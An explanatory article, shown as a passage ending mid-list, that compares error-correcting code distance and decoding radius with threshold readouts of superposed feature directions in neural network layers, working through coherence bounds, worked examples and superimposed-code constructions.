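# Minimum distance, decoding radius and activation thresholds in reading features from neural networks

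## What are minimum distance and decoding radius, and what is a feature readout?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation. Researchers often treat the activation as a sum of directions in space, one for each property, or feature, of the input that the layer represents. For example, one feature could be that a text is in French, and another that a picture contains a dog's snout. A layer with n numbers can hold more than n features, but then the directions overlap, and any unit that picks out one feature also picks up a little of the others. A threshold can remove this interference if it is small enough, which depends on the angles between the directions, how many features are active together and where the threshold is set. Two notions from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels, fit this problem fairly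 well. They are the minimum distance of a code and the radius within which a decoder can correct an error or at least detect it.

### Distance and radius in a code

Hamming wrote *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) with relay computers in mind. Two machines with 8,900 relays between them had two or three relay failures a day. Self-checking circuits detected the failures but could not repair them, so when the machines ran unattended at night and at weekends, a failure often halted the computation. Hamming wanted the machines to correct errors and continue.

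A code here is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, all of the same length, called codewords. The sender transmits only codewords, the channel may flip some of the bits, and the receiver tries to work out which codeword was sent. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the number of flips needed to turn one into the other. The minimum distance D of the code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords.

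Fewer than D flips cannot turn one codeword into another, so after 1 to D−1 errors the receiver holds a string outside the code and knows that something went wrong. Correcting errors requires a larger minimum distance than detecting the same number. Consider a ball of radius t around each codeword, containing every string within t flips of it. If a string lay in two balls, the codewords at their centres would be at most 2t apart, by the triangle inequality. So when 2t is less than D, the balls do not overlap, and a receiver who gets a string with at most t errors can recover the original as the only codeword within t flips. The largest such t is ⌊(D−1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

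A decoder can use a smaller radius than the minimum distance D allows. The lecture-note chapter *Sphere Packing and Shannon's Theorem* describes decoders with an adjustable radius t. Such a decoder looks for codewords within distance t of the received string, outputs the codeword if there is exactly one, and otherwise reports an error. It outputs a wrong codeword only if errors bring the string within t of that codeword, which takes at least D−t flips. A decoder can therefore correct up to t errors while detecting up to e (with e at least t) exactly when t + e is less than D.

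The five-bit repetition code shows all of this on a small scale. It has two codewords, 00000 for the message 0 and 11111 for the message 1, and D is 5. Decoders with radius 2, 1 and 0 treat the 32 possible strings as follows:

| Number of 1s received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius 1 | 0 | 0 | error | error | 1 | 1 |
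| Radius 0 | 0 | error | error | error | error | 1 |

Suppose the sender transmits 00000. With radius 2, the decoder corrects up to two flips, but three flips make it return the wrong codeword without warning. With radius 0, it corrects nothing but detects up to four flips. With radius 1, it corrects one flip and detects but does not correct two or three, while four flips make it return the wrong codeword. Hamming lists these same three uses for any code with minimum distance 5. In each, t + e = 4, so correcting one more error means detecting one fewer.

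Whether it is better to detect errors or correct them depends on what the receiver can do after detecting one. Chandak, in *Error Correction Codes*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, notes that the usual response is to ask for the message again. Delays on satellite links are too long for that, so engineers use strong error correction instead.

The balls also show why a larger minimum distance leaves room for fewer codewords. In the space of five-bit strings, a ball of radius 2 holds 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 strings, so two such balls fill the space exactly and leave no room for a third codeword. A ball of radius 1 holds only 6 strings, which leaves room for at most five codewords. Chandak gives a code with four codewords (00000, 00111, 11100 and 11011) and a minimum distance of 3. It carries two message bits instead of one in the same five positions, but corrects one error instead of two.

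Bit errors come in whole numbers, but in a space where an error can have any size, the same arguments give a correction radius of D/2 and a detection radius of D, with success guaranteed for every error strictly smaller than the relevant radius. Both guarantees cover the worst possible error, and a typical error is often easier to correct or detect. *Sphere Packing and Shannon's Theorem* points out that decoding only up to half the minimum distance is not enough to prove Shannon's theorem, which gives the maximum rate at which messages can be sent reliably over a noisy channel. The proof uses a radius slightly larger than the number of errors the channel usually makes, and it allows decoding to fail in rare cases.

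### Features as directions, and the unit that reads them

The network half of the comparison owes its usual form to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. In their model each feature i has a direction φ_i, and the activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

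x = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_Fφ_F

Here F is the number of features. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every direction has length 1 and every feature is either on (f = 1) or off (f = 0). The activation is then the sum of the directions of the active features, and we call this sum the state of that set of active features.

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another. If the number of features F exceeds n, some pair must overlap, meaning that the inner product φ_i·φ_j is not zero. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the classical result that the squared inner products, averaged over all pairs of different features, are at least (F−n)/(n(F−1)). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.0009, which corresponds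 to a typical inner product of 0.03, or an angle of about 88 degrees instead of 90. A single overlap of that size does little harm, but the overlaps of many active features can add up, so superposition works best when features are sparse, with at most a small number s active at once.

A later part of the network reads a feature with a unit of the form ReLU(w·x − θ). The unit takes the inner product of the activation with a probe vector w, subtracts a threshold θ, and the ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. (In a network the −θ appears as a negative bias.) The unit fires when its score w·x exceeds θ. If the probe is the feature's own direction, the score is

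φ_i·x = f_i + the sum of φ_i·φ_j over the other active features j

The first term is the signal, 1 or 0, and the rest is interference. Interference can raise the score of an absent feature above θ, which is a misfire, or lower the score of a present feature to θ or below, which is a miss.

Deciding whether a feature is on is easier than measuring its strength, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) distinguish the two tasks in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout recovers the strength of every feature exactly. But a threshold decision is correct whenever the score falls on the right side of the threshold, so every decision can be correct even when nearly every score is slightly off. Their default threshold is 1/2, halfway between the error-free scores for off and on.

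Five features in two dimensions make a case small enough to work by hand. When features are sparse, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arrange them as a regular pentagon, with a direction every 72 degrees. Neighbours then have an inner product of 0.31 and non-neighbours one of −0.81. With the features numbered around the circle, the scores are these:

| Active features | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
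|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is active alone, feature 2 is absent but scores 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 excludes that score, and the ReLU would zero the negative scores anyway. Features 1 and 2 are also read correctly when they are active together. When features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 2 receives 0.31 from each and is wrongly read as active at 0.62, while features 1 and 3 reduce each other's scores to 0.19 and are both missed. No other threshold would read this state correctly, because the absent feature scores higher than the two present ones.

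So whether the readout is correct depends on which features are active together, as well as how many. The same table shows that negative interference causes the two misses when features 1 and 3 are both active. Elhage and colleagues observe that it does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes it, and that training favours it for that reason. They also found that training gave the pentagon a slightly negative bias, which reduces the positive interference from neighbours.

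### Setting the two side by side

The idea of treating overlap as noise is older than the study of features in networks. Sparse coding and compressed sensing, from neuroscience and mathematics respectively, deal with a long vector that has few non-zero entries and is observed through fewer measurements than it has entries. Shi and colleagues treat reading superposed features as the same problem. Elhage and colleagues noted the connection to compressed sensing in 2022 and described interference as "noise" that a nonlinear unit can filter out. Later work introduced the vocabulary of error correction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs "error correction layers", which round each feature's score back towards 0 or 1, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a network needs some such mechanism to compute with superposed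 features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on coding theory more directly, taking a lemma from the theory of sparse superposition codes. These are channel codes whose codewords are sums of a few random vectors, much as a state is a sum of a few feature directions.

The correspondence runs roughly like this:

| In a code | In a layer |
|---|---|
| Codeword | A feature direction, or a whole state |
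| Length of the string | Width n |
| Channel noise | Interference from other active features |
| Minimum distance D | Smallest distance between two states, which follows from the angles between directions |
| Decoder | Readout with threshold θ |
| Decoding radius | Margin between a clean score and θ |
| Wrong output | Misfire or miss |

The correspondence is weak in two of these rows, one of which is the row for noise. A channel flips bits independently of the message, whereas interference comes from the other features in the same state, which are part of the message, and disappears if they switch off. For a given set of active features, interference is not random. This is also why the top row offers two candidates for the codeword. If the codeword is a single direction, the remaining active features act as noise. If it is the whole state, then in this simple model the activation equals the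 codeword exactly, and there is no error to correct. The part of an activation that no feature accounts for, which Shi and colleagues write as a separate residual term, could count as channel noise for a whole state.

The row for the decoder is weak because each readout uses only one score. A nearest-codeword decoder compares the entire received string with every codeword, and a joint decoder for a layer would compare the entire activation with every possible state. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 along direction 2, and no other set of at most two features produces that vector. A joint decoder with a list of all sixteen such states would therefore identify the pair correctly, whereas the five separate readouts get three features wrong on the same activation.

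Separate readouts are not independent, because they all take their scores from the same vector. Their errors tend to occur together, as the three in the pentagon do. Li and colleagues prove that, for random directions, this affects how wide a layer must be. Driving the expected number of wrong outputs to zero can take more width than making every output correct with high probability, because a rare unlucky draw produces many errors at once and raises the average.

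Half the minimum distance between states, D/2, is an upper limit on the disturbance that any set of readouts can tolerate. If the readouts identify every state correctly under any disturbance up to size r, the balls of radius r around the states cannot overlap, so r cannot exceed D/2. A particular set of readouts can tolerate less. The sixteen states of the pentagon are all distinct, so D is greater than zero, but the readouts fail on features 1 and 3 even with no disturbance.

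## How do angles between feature directions become distances between states?

The limit D/2 is a distance, but researchers usually describe feature directions by the angles between them. If only one feature is active at a time, the angle between two directions determines how far apart the two states are. If several are active, each state is a sum of directions, and the pairwise angles only limit the distances between states.

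### States with one active feature

Suppose that exactly one feature is active, so that the possible states are the F directions themselves. For two unit vectors at an angle α,

|φ_i − φ_j|² = |φ_i|² + |φ_j|² − 2φ_i·φ_j = 2 − 2cos α

The distance is therefore √(2 − 2cos α), which equals 2 sin(α/2). It is 1 for directions at 60 degrees, about 1.41 for directions at right angles, and 2 for opposite directions.

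Coding theorists call a set of points on the unit sphere a spherical code and usually describe it by c, the largest cosine between any two of its points. The minimum distance is then D = √(2 − 2c), which *Constant-Weight Array Codes* (2017) gives in the form c = 1 − D²/2. Like Hamming's balls, caps of angular radius α/2 around the points do not overlap if every pair of points is at least an angle α apart (*Asymptotic bounds for spherical codes*, 2018).

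The cosine c is signed, whereas the coherence μ is the largest inner product in absolute value. Two opposite directions have μ = 1, the worst possible coherence, although they are as far apart as unit vectors can be. c and μ are equal when the inner product with the largest absolute value is positive, and the examples below with one active feature assume that it is.

### Directions made from binary codewords

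Binary codes provide ready-made sets of directions, with an exact conversion from Hamming distance to angle. Take codewords of length n and replace each 0 by 1/√n and each 1 by −1/√n, which gives vectors of length 1. A position where two codewords agree adds 1/n to their inner product, and a position where they differ subtracts 1/n. If they differ in H positions, then

cos α = (n − H)/n − H/n = 1 − 2H/n

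and the squared distance is 4H/n. In Chandak's code with four codewords of length 5, pairs that differ in three positions have a cosine of −0.2, and pairs that differ in four have a cosine of −0.6.

That code has fewer words than positions, so it is not an example of superposition. *Linear Programming Bounds* (2019) works out a larger case, the Kerdock codes, which have n² codewords of length n. Any two codewords have a cosine of 1/√n, 0, −1/√n or −1. With n = 16, this gives 256 directions in 16 dimensions. The closest pairs differ in 6 of the 16 positions and are still about 76 degrees apart.

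A second conversion suits features that each use only a few neurons. Let every codeword contain exactly w ones, and let the direction have the value 1/√w at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Two codewords that share k ones have a cosine of k/w and differ in H = 2(w − k) positions, so

cos α = 1 − H/(2w)

For example, nine neurons in a 3×3 grid can represent one feature for each row, each column and each of the six diagonals that wrap around the edges. This gives twelve features in nine dimensions, each with w = 3. Any two features share either one neuron (H = 4, cosine 1/3) or none (H = 6, cosine 0).

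These vectors have no negative entries, so no two can be more than 90 degrees apart. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) describes a variant that shifts the two values so that the entries of every vector add up to zero, while its length stays 1. The squared distance becomes nH/(w(n − w)), which raises the smallest squared distance in the grid from 4/3 to 2. Features that share a neuron are now at right angles, and features that share none are 120 degrees apart. The codewords and their Hamming distances have not changed, so the angles depend on the numbers that stand for 0 and 1 as well as on the code.

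### How much noise each decoder tolerates

Now add a disturbance e to the activation, so that x = φ_i + e. A decoder that chooses the nearest direction has the usual correction radius of D/2. For unit vectors,

|x − φ_j|² = |x|² + 1 − 2φ_j·x

so the nearest direction is simply the one with the highest score. This decoder compares the scores with one another and needs no fixed threshold.

A separate readout of feature i uses only the score φ_i·x. Without noise, this score is 1 when feature i is active and at most μ when another feature is active. The best threshold is halfway between these values, at (1 + μ)/2, which leaves a margin of (1 − μ)/2 on either side. A disturbance changes the score by at most its own length, and by exactly that much when it is parallel to φ_i. The readout is therefore correct for every disturbance shorter than (1 − μ)/2.

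Since D² = 2 − 2μ, this radius equals (D/2)². D/2 is less than 1, so its square is smaller, and the threshold always tolerates a smaller perturbation than the nearest-direction decoder. Two neighbouring states are a distance D apart, but only the part of that gap along φ_i, which has length 1 − μ, changes the score.

| μ | Angle | D | Nearest direction tolerates | Midpoint threshold tolerates | Nearest state tolerates if "nothing active" is a state |
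|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column covers the case where no feature is active, which is common when features are sparse. The activation is then the zero vector, which is at distance 1 from every direction. If μ is at most 0.5, the directions are at least 1 apart, so the minimum distance drops to 1 and the radius to 0.5. The decoder also has to check the size of the highest score. Since x is closer to a direction than to the zero vector exactly when that direction's score exceeds 1/2, the decoder picks the direction with the highest score but reports that nothing is active if that score is below 1/2.

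Adding the empty state to the list does not reduce the error that the midpoint threshold can tolerate, because that state's score of 0 is no higher than μ, which the threshold already had to exclude. Separate thresholds therefore tolerate as much error as a joint decoder when the directions are orthogonal, but only half as much when μ = 0.5.

### The smallest possible overlap

With more features than dimensions, μ cannot be zero, and the Welch bound gives the least it can be. The proof is short. Put all the inner products φ_i·φ_j in a table with F rows and F columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of this matrix add up to F. At most n of them are non-zero, because the directions lie in n dimensions, so their squares add up to at least F²/n. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the F ones on the diagonal and dividing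 by the F(F − 1) remaining entries gives the average squared overlap quoted earlier, (F − n)/(n(F − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so

μ ≥ √((F − n)/(n(F − 1)))

Directions meet the bound exactly only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, up to sign, and the directions cover the space evenly, meaning that the squared scores add up to the same total for every activation of length 1. Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, call such arrangements equiangular tight frames and say they seem to be rare. The Kerdock code with n = 16 comes close to the bound. Keeping one direction from each opposite pair leaves 128 directions with μ = 0.25, against a bound of 0.235.

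The bound comes from an average, so it gives little information about the closest pair in a given layer. Borobia and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the layer stores several copies of one set of orthogonal directions. The average overlap is exactly the minimum, yet features that share a direction are at distance 0, and no decoder can tell which of them is active. The regular pentagon also attains the minimum average, but its largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, compared with a bound of 0.61 for five directions in two dimensions.

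For F much larger than n, the bound levels off near 1/√n and no longer says how many directions fit at a given angle. Random directions give a concrete answer, though not the best possible one. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the distribution of the smallest angle among F independent random directions. A single pair typically has an inner product of about 1/√n in size, but there are F(F − 1)/2 pairs, and the closest of them has an inner product of roughly

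2√(ln F / n)

This holds when ln F is small compared with n. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) gives the same expression for the coherence. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the expression gives about 0.19, more than six times the Welch bound of 0.03.

If F instead grows exponentially with the width, as e^(βn), the smallest angle settles at a fixed value, with cosine √(1 − e^(−4β)). Turned around, this means that the number of random directions with no cosine above c grows roughly as (1 − c²)^(−n/4). For a width of 1,000, the density that Cai and colleagues give for the inner product of a random pair leads to these approximate numbers:

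| Largest cosine allowed | D | Random directions with an even chance of staying below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 125,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 10¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10³² |

At a limit of 0.1, random choice gives far fewer directions than the 1,000 in an orthogonal set. It gives more than 1,000 once the limit passes about 0.15, and the number grows extremely fast as the limit rises further. If only the distances between single features matter, a layer of moderate width therefore has room for more features than any network would need.

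### States with several active features

Feature directions can be far apart even when different sums of them are equal. In the 3×3 grid, the three rows cover every neuron once, and so do the three columns, so the state "all rows active" is the same vector as the state "all columns active". Shi and colleagues give a smaller example with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. These are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, but they add to zero, so having all three active gives the same vector as having none active.

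The relevant minimum distance is therefore the smallest distance between two sums. Ericson and Györfi (1988) studied this distance in *Superimposed Codes in R^n* for a communications problem in which F users share a channel. Each user sends their own unit vector when active and zeros otherwise. At most s users are active at once, and the receiver must work out which ones from the sum of their vectors, possibly with noise added. With features in place of users, the received vector is the activation. Ericson and Györfi call a set of unit vectors a superimposed code with distance d if the sums of any two different subsets of at most s vectors are at least d apart. When the noise is smaller than d/2, the receiver can always identify the active users.

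The minimum distance d cannot exceed 1, because the empty state and a state with one active feature are 1 apart. Ericson and Györfi also observe that subtracting one state from another cancels the features active in both, so the distance between them depends only on the features in which they differ. There are at most 2s of these.

A lower bound on the distance follows by expanding a square. Suppose two states differ in p features. Their difference is the sum of those p directions, with a plus sign for each feature active only in the first state and a minus sign for each active only in the second. The squared length of this sum has p terms equal to 1, one for each direction with itself, and p(p − 1) cross terms of size at most μ. In the worst case every cross term is negative and as large as possible, so

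squared distance ≥ p − p(p − 1)μ = p(1 − (p − 1)μ)

The right side is positive when (p − 1)μ is less than 1. The largest possible p is 2s, so all states with at most s active features are distinct if

(2s − 1)μ < 1

The bound also gives a minimum distance between states. The expression p(1 − (p − 1)μ) is concave in p, so its smallest value for p from 1 to 2s is at one of the two ends. It equals 1 at p = 1 and 2s(1 − (2s − 1)μ) at p = 2s, which is at least 1 exactly when μ is at most 1/(2s). Up to that coherence, the minimum distance between states is therefore 1, the same as for orthogonal directions, and a joint decoder tolerates the same disturbance of 1/2. As μ increases from 1/(2s) to 1/(2s − 1), a fairly narrow range, the guaranteed distance falls from 1 to 0.

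| Active at once, s | Minimum distance is 1 if μ is at most | States are distinct if μ is below | Width needed when F is much larger than n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | over 9 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | over 25 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | over 81 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.053 | over 361 |

The last column combines the condition with the Welch bound. If μ is at least about 1/√n, then (2s − 1)μ can be below 1 only if n exceeds about (2s − 1)². The width needed for this guarantee therefore grows with the square of the number of active features. Fickus and colleagues describe the same limit in compressed sensing, where it is called the square-root bottleneck. They use the coherence to show that any k directions are linearly independent when (k − 1)μ is less than 1. With k = 2s, the activation therefore determines both which features are active and how strongly.

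For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.19, so the condition guarantees that states are distinct only if each has at most three active features. Even an arrangement that reached the Welch bound would raise this limit only to 17.

### Four directions that reach the bound and still collide

The condition (2s − 1)μ < 1 cannot be relaxed, even to allow equality. Let c² = 1/3 and q² = 2/3, and take these four directions in three dimensions:

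φ₁ = (c, q, 0), φ₂ = (c, −q, 0), φ₃ = (c, 0, q), φ₄ = (c, 0, −q)

The inner product of φ₁ and φ₂ is c² − q² = −1/3, and so is that of φ₃ and φ₄. Every other pair has the inner product c² = 1/3. The coherence is therefore 1/3, which is also the Welch bound for four directions in three dimensions, so no arrangement has smaller overlaps. Yet

φ₁ + φ₂ = (2c, 0, 0) = φ₃ + φ₄

With two features active, (2s − 1)μ equals 1, so the guaranteed distance is 0. Features 1 and 2 together produce the same activation as features 3 and 4 together. All four readouts are 2/3 in both cases, and a joint decoder cannot distinguish the two pairs either.

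Fickus and colleagues explain when this happens. In any set of directions, the smallest linearly dependent subset has at least 1 + 1/μ members. An equiangular tight frame has a subset of exactly that size if and only if it contains a regular simplex. A regular simplex is a set of k + 1 equiangular directions spread evenly over k dimensions, such as the three at 120 degrees. For real vectors, the members of a simplex add up to zero when each is given a suitable sign. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two sets of features with the same sum. In the example, the set of four is a simplex with two plus signs and two minus signs. Fickus and colleagues call equiangular tight frames that contain a simplex the "worst of the best", because their pairwise overlaps are as small as possible but so is their smallest dependent subset. They report that a large proportion of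 the known infinite families are of this kind.

The signs of the overlaps matter as well as their sizes. Reversing φ₃ and φ₄ makes the four directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every inner product is now −1/3, and the coherence is still 1/3 because it depends only on the sizes of the inner products. But φ₁ + φ₂ is now the opposite of φ₃ + φ₄, so those two states are 2.31 apart. The minimum distance between all states with at most two active features rises from 0 to 1, its largest possible value. Reversing a direction changes the set of states because a feature here is either off or on, never −1. Shi and colleagues list the tetrahedron among the shapes that Elhage and colleagues observed in their trained toy networks.

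### How many features a joint decoder could separate

The coherence guarantee assumes that all cross terms take their worst possible values at once. With random directions, the cross terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so states can remain far apart well beyond the point where the guarantee stops applying.

Ericson and Györfi make this precise with directions whose entries are 1/√n or −1/√n, each chosen by a coin flip. If two states differ in an odd number of features, they are at least 1 apart. Each coordinate of their difference is then a sum of an odd number of terms ±1/√n, which cannot add up to zero, so each of the n coordinates contributes at least 1/n to the squared distance. States that differ in an even number of features can be close, but for any pair the probability of this falls exponentially with the width n. Fewer than F^(2k) pairs of states differ in 2k features. If F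 is not too large, the probabilities for all pairs add up to less than 1, so some choice of directions keeps every pair of states apart.

This argument allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the width while s and d stay fixed. For large s, ln F can reach about n·(ln s)/(4s). *Weighted Superimposed Codes and Constrained Integer Compressed Sensing* (2008) obtains the same leading term for random directions with Gaussian entries. The required width is then about 4s·ln F / ln s, which grows a little more slowly than s. For a million features with at most 100 active, this comes to about 1,200 dimensions, although the formula leaves out smaller terms. The condition on coherence would require almost 40,000.

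Ericson and Györfi also found an upper limit by packing balls. A sum of at most s unit vectors is no longer than s, so all states lie inside a ball of radius s. The balls of radius d/2 around the states do not overlap, and comparing volumes limits their number. For large s, this gives at most n·(ln s)/s for ln F, four times the value that random directions achieve. Furedi and Ruszinko (1999) halved the limit, to n·(ln s)/(2s). They showed that most sums of exactly s directions lie within a distance of order √s from a common centre, so the balls must fit into a much smaller space. The leading terms of these limits do not contain d, so when many features are active, requiring states to be 1 apart instead of 0.1 apart lowers them only slightly.

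But these results only show that a distance exists and don't provide a way to use it. With 10,000 features and exactly ten active, a decoder that compared the activation with every state would have to check about 3 × 10³³ states. Shi and colleagues describe sparse-optimisation methods that avoid this search and need a width roughly proportional to s, provided the directions meet stricter conditions than small pairwise overlap. Those methods also solve an optimisation problem for each activation, which a single threshold readout cannot do.

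### What the pentagon's distances leave out

Both kinds of decoder are simple enough to compare completely for the regular pentagon. With at most one active feature, the states are the five feature directions and the zero vector, and the minimum distance is 1. When two neighbouring features are active, they add up to a vector of length 1.618 pointing halfway between them. Two non-neighbours also add up to a vector pointing halfway between them, but its length is only 0.618. For example, the sum of features 1 and 3 points along φ₂.

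The state nearest to that sum is feature 2 on its own, 0.382 further along the same line. No two of the sixteen states are closer than this, so a joint decoder identifies each of them under any disturbance smaller than 0.191. The condition (2s − 1)μ < 1 fails here, since μ is 0.809 and the left side is 2.43. It is sufficient for distinct states but not necessary. The minimum distance of the pentagon remains 0.382 for up to four active features, and drops to 0 only when all five can be active, because the five directions add to zero.

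Separate readouts already fail when features 1 and 3 are active, because the absent feature 2 then scores higher than either. A different probe would not fix the readout of feature 1. The sum of features 1 and 3 lies on the straight line between the zero vector and φ₂, and feature 1 is absent at both ends of that line. Any readout with a single score and a threshold that marks feature 1 as absent at both ends also marks it as absent everywhere between them, including at the sum, where it is present.

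## How much interference can a threshold absorb in the worst case?

The pentagon's readouts fail with two active features because its directions overlap heavily. When the overlaps are smaller, separate readouts can handle several active features at once, and the coherence μ is enough to calculate how many are always safe. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every other active feature overlaps the one being read by the full μ and shifts its score in the harmful direction.

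### The budget for one readout

Suppose that each readout uses its feature's own direction as the probe and that at most s features are active. A present feature contributes 1 to its own score, and up to s − 1 others can each lower the score by μ. An absent feature contributes nothing, and up to s others can each raise its score by μ. Therefore

score of a present feature ≥ 1 − (s − 1)μ

score of an absent feature ≤ sμ

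Any threshold between these two limits reads every such state correctly. Borobia and colleagues set the threshold at 1/2 and allow for noise that changes each score by at most ν. They prove that every decision is correct if sμ + ν is below 1/2, with a margin of 1/2 − sμ − ν.

The two limits do not lie symmetrically around 1/2, because an absent feature can receive interference from one more feature than a present one. The point halfway between them is (1 + μ)/2, which does not depend on s. It leaves a margin of

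(1 − (2s − 1)μ)/2

on both sides, which is μ/2 more than a threshold of 1/2 leaves. For μ = 0.1, the best threshold is 0.55:

| Active at once, s | Highest score if absent | Lowest score if present | Margin at θ = 0.5 | Margin at θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 |
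| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none | none |

A threshold of 0.5 is safe for up to four active features. With five, an absent feature can score exactly 0.5, and the slightest noise can then cause a misfire. Raising the threshold to 0.55 makes five safe as well. With six, an absent feature could score higher than a present one, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. The readouts may still work, since few layers contain a feature with six neighbours that all overlap it by the full μ. But some arrangements reach the limit, such as the four directions with coherence 1/3 described earlier, whose readouts fail with only two active features.

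The margin is positive when (2s − 1)μ is less than 1, which is also the condition that keeps all the states distinct. Judged by coherence alone, a joint decoder can therefore handle no more active features than separate thresholds can, but it tolerates much more noise. With μ = 0.1 and s = 5, the states are at least 1 apart, so a joint decoder withstands any disturbance of the activation shorter than 0.5, while separate thresholds are guaranteed to withstand disturbances only up to 0.05.

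For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 is safe for two active features and a threshold of 0.6 is safe for three.

### When features differ in strength

So far every active feature has had strength 1. If strengths range from f_min to f_max, the worst case for a readout is a weak feature among strong ones. A present feature may then score as little as f_min − (s − 1)μf_max, and an absent one as much as sμf_max. A fixed threshold can separate them if

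f_min > (2s − 1)μ f_max

With μ = 0.1, the weakest active feature must be more than half as strong as the strongest when three features are active, and more than 90% as strong when five are. Some lower limit on strength is necessary for any set of directions. As Borobia and colleagues point out, a state with a barely active feature is almost the same vector as the state without it, so no readout can keep a fixed margin between the two.

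Decoders from compressed sensing do not need the strengths to be similar. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, greedily picks the direction with the largest score in absolute value, fits the strengths of all the directions picked so far, subtracts the fitted sum from the activation and repeats this on the remainder. It thus removes strong features before it has to find weak ones. At every step, the remainder is a combination of the active directions. If c is the largest strength in that combination, the corresponding feature scores at least c(1 − (s − 1)μ) in absolute value, while an absent feature scores at most csμ. The next pick is therefore an active feature whenever (2s − 1)μ is less than 1, however weak the other features are.

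The same condition, (2s − 1)μ < 1, is sufficient for basis pursuit, which finds the combination of strengths that produces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose that two different combinations produce the same activation, and let h_i be the difference between their strengths for feature i. Then the sum of all h_jφ_j is zero. Taking the inner product with φ_i shows that |h_i| is at most μ times the sum of the other |h_j|, so |h_i| is at most a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total. Any s features together therefore hold less than half of the total if 2sμ < 1 + μ, which is the same condition rearranged. Moving from the true combination to another one can lower the sum of absolute values only at the s active features, and raises it by more at the others, so the true combination has the smallest sum.

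When all strengths are equal, the same condition is therefore sufficient for thresholds, the greedy method and basis pursuit. When strengths vary, it is still sufficient for the two compressed-sensing methods but not for a threshold.

### Directions without negative entries

Only negative overlaps can lower the score of a present feature. If no direction has a negative entry, no two directions have a negative inner product, and a present feature always scores at least 1. With a threshold below 1, misses cannot occur at all. To prevent misfires as well, the threshold must be at least sμ, so the condition relaxes from (2s − 1)μ < 1 to

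sμ < 1

The best threshold is now (1 + sμ)/2, with a margin of (1 − sμ)/2.

The earlier set of twelve features on a 3×3 grid of neurons has coherence 1/3, so the general condition covers only one active feature, while the relaxed one covers two. With three active features, the readouts can fail. Each column shares one neuron with every row, so when all three rows are active, each inactive column scores 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as if it alone were active.

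Kautz and Singleton built much larger sets of this kind in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* (1964). They combined codewords by OR instead of addition, but the same limit on overlaps works for both. In one construction, the neurons form a grid of q columns and q rows, where q is a prime number. Each feature corresponds to a polynomial of degree less than k, with arithmetic modulo q. The feature uses one neuron per column, in the row given by the polynomial's value at that column. Two different polynomials agree in at most k − 1 columns, so μ is (k − 1)/q and the thresholds work if s(k − 1) is less than q.

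With q = 31 and k = 3, this gives 29,791 features on 961 neurons, and thresholds correctly read every state with up to 15 active features. The general condition guarantees this only up to eight active features. For the same number of features, random directions would need about 35,000 dimensions before their coherence guaranteed correct readings with up to 15 active. The margin is only 0.016 with 15 active features, but it increases to 0.24 if the threshold has to allow for no more than eight.

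The limit of 15 is exact for these readouts. Two quadratic polynomials can agree in two columns, so 16 active features can cover all 31 neurons of an absent feature. The absent feature then scores more than 1, the score it would have if it alone were active.

### The overlaps of a single feature

Coherence describes only the closest pair of directions in the layer. Most features have no overlap as large as μ, and even a feature in the closest pair may have only one. A better limit for feature i uses its own list of overlaps with the other features:

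- Its highest score when absent is the sum of its s largest positive overlaps.
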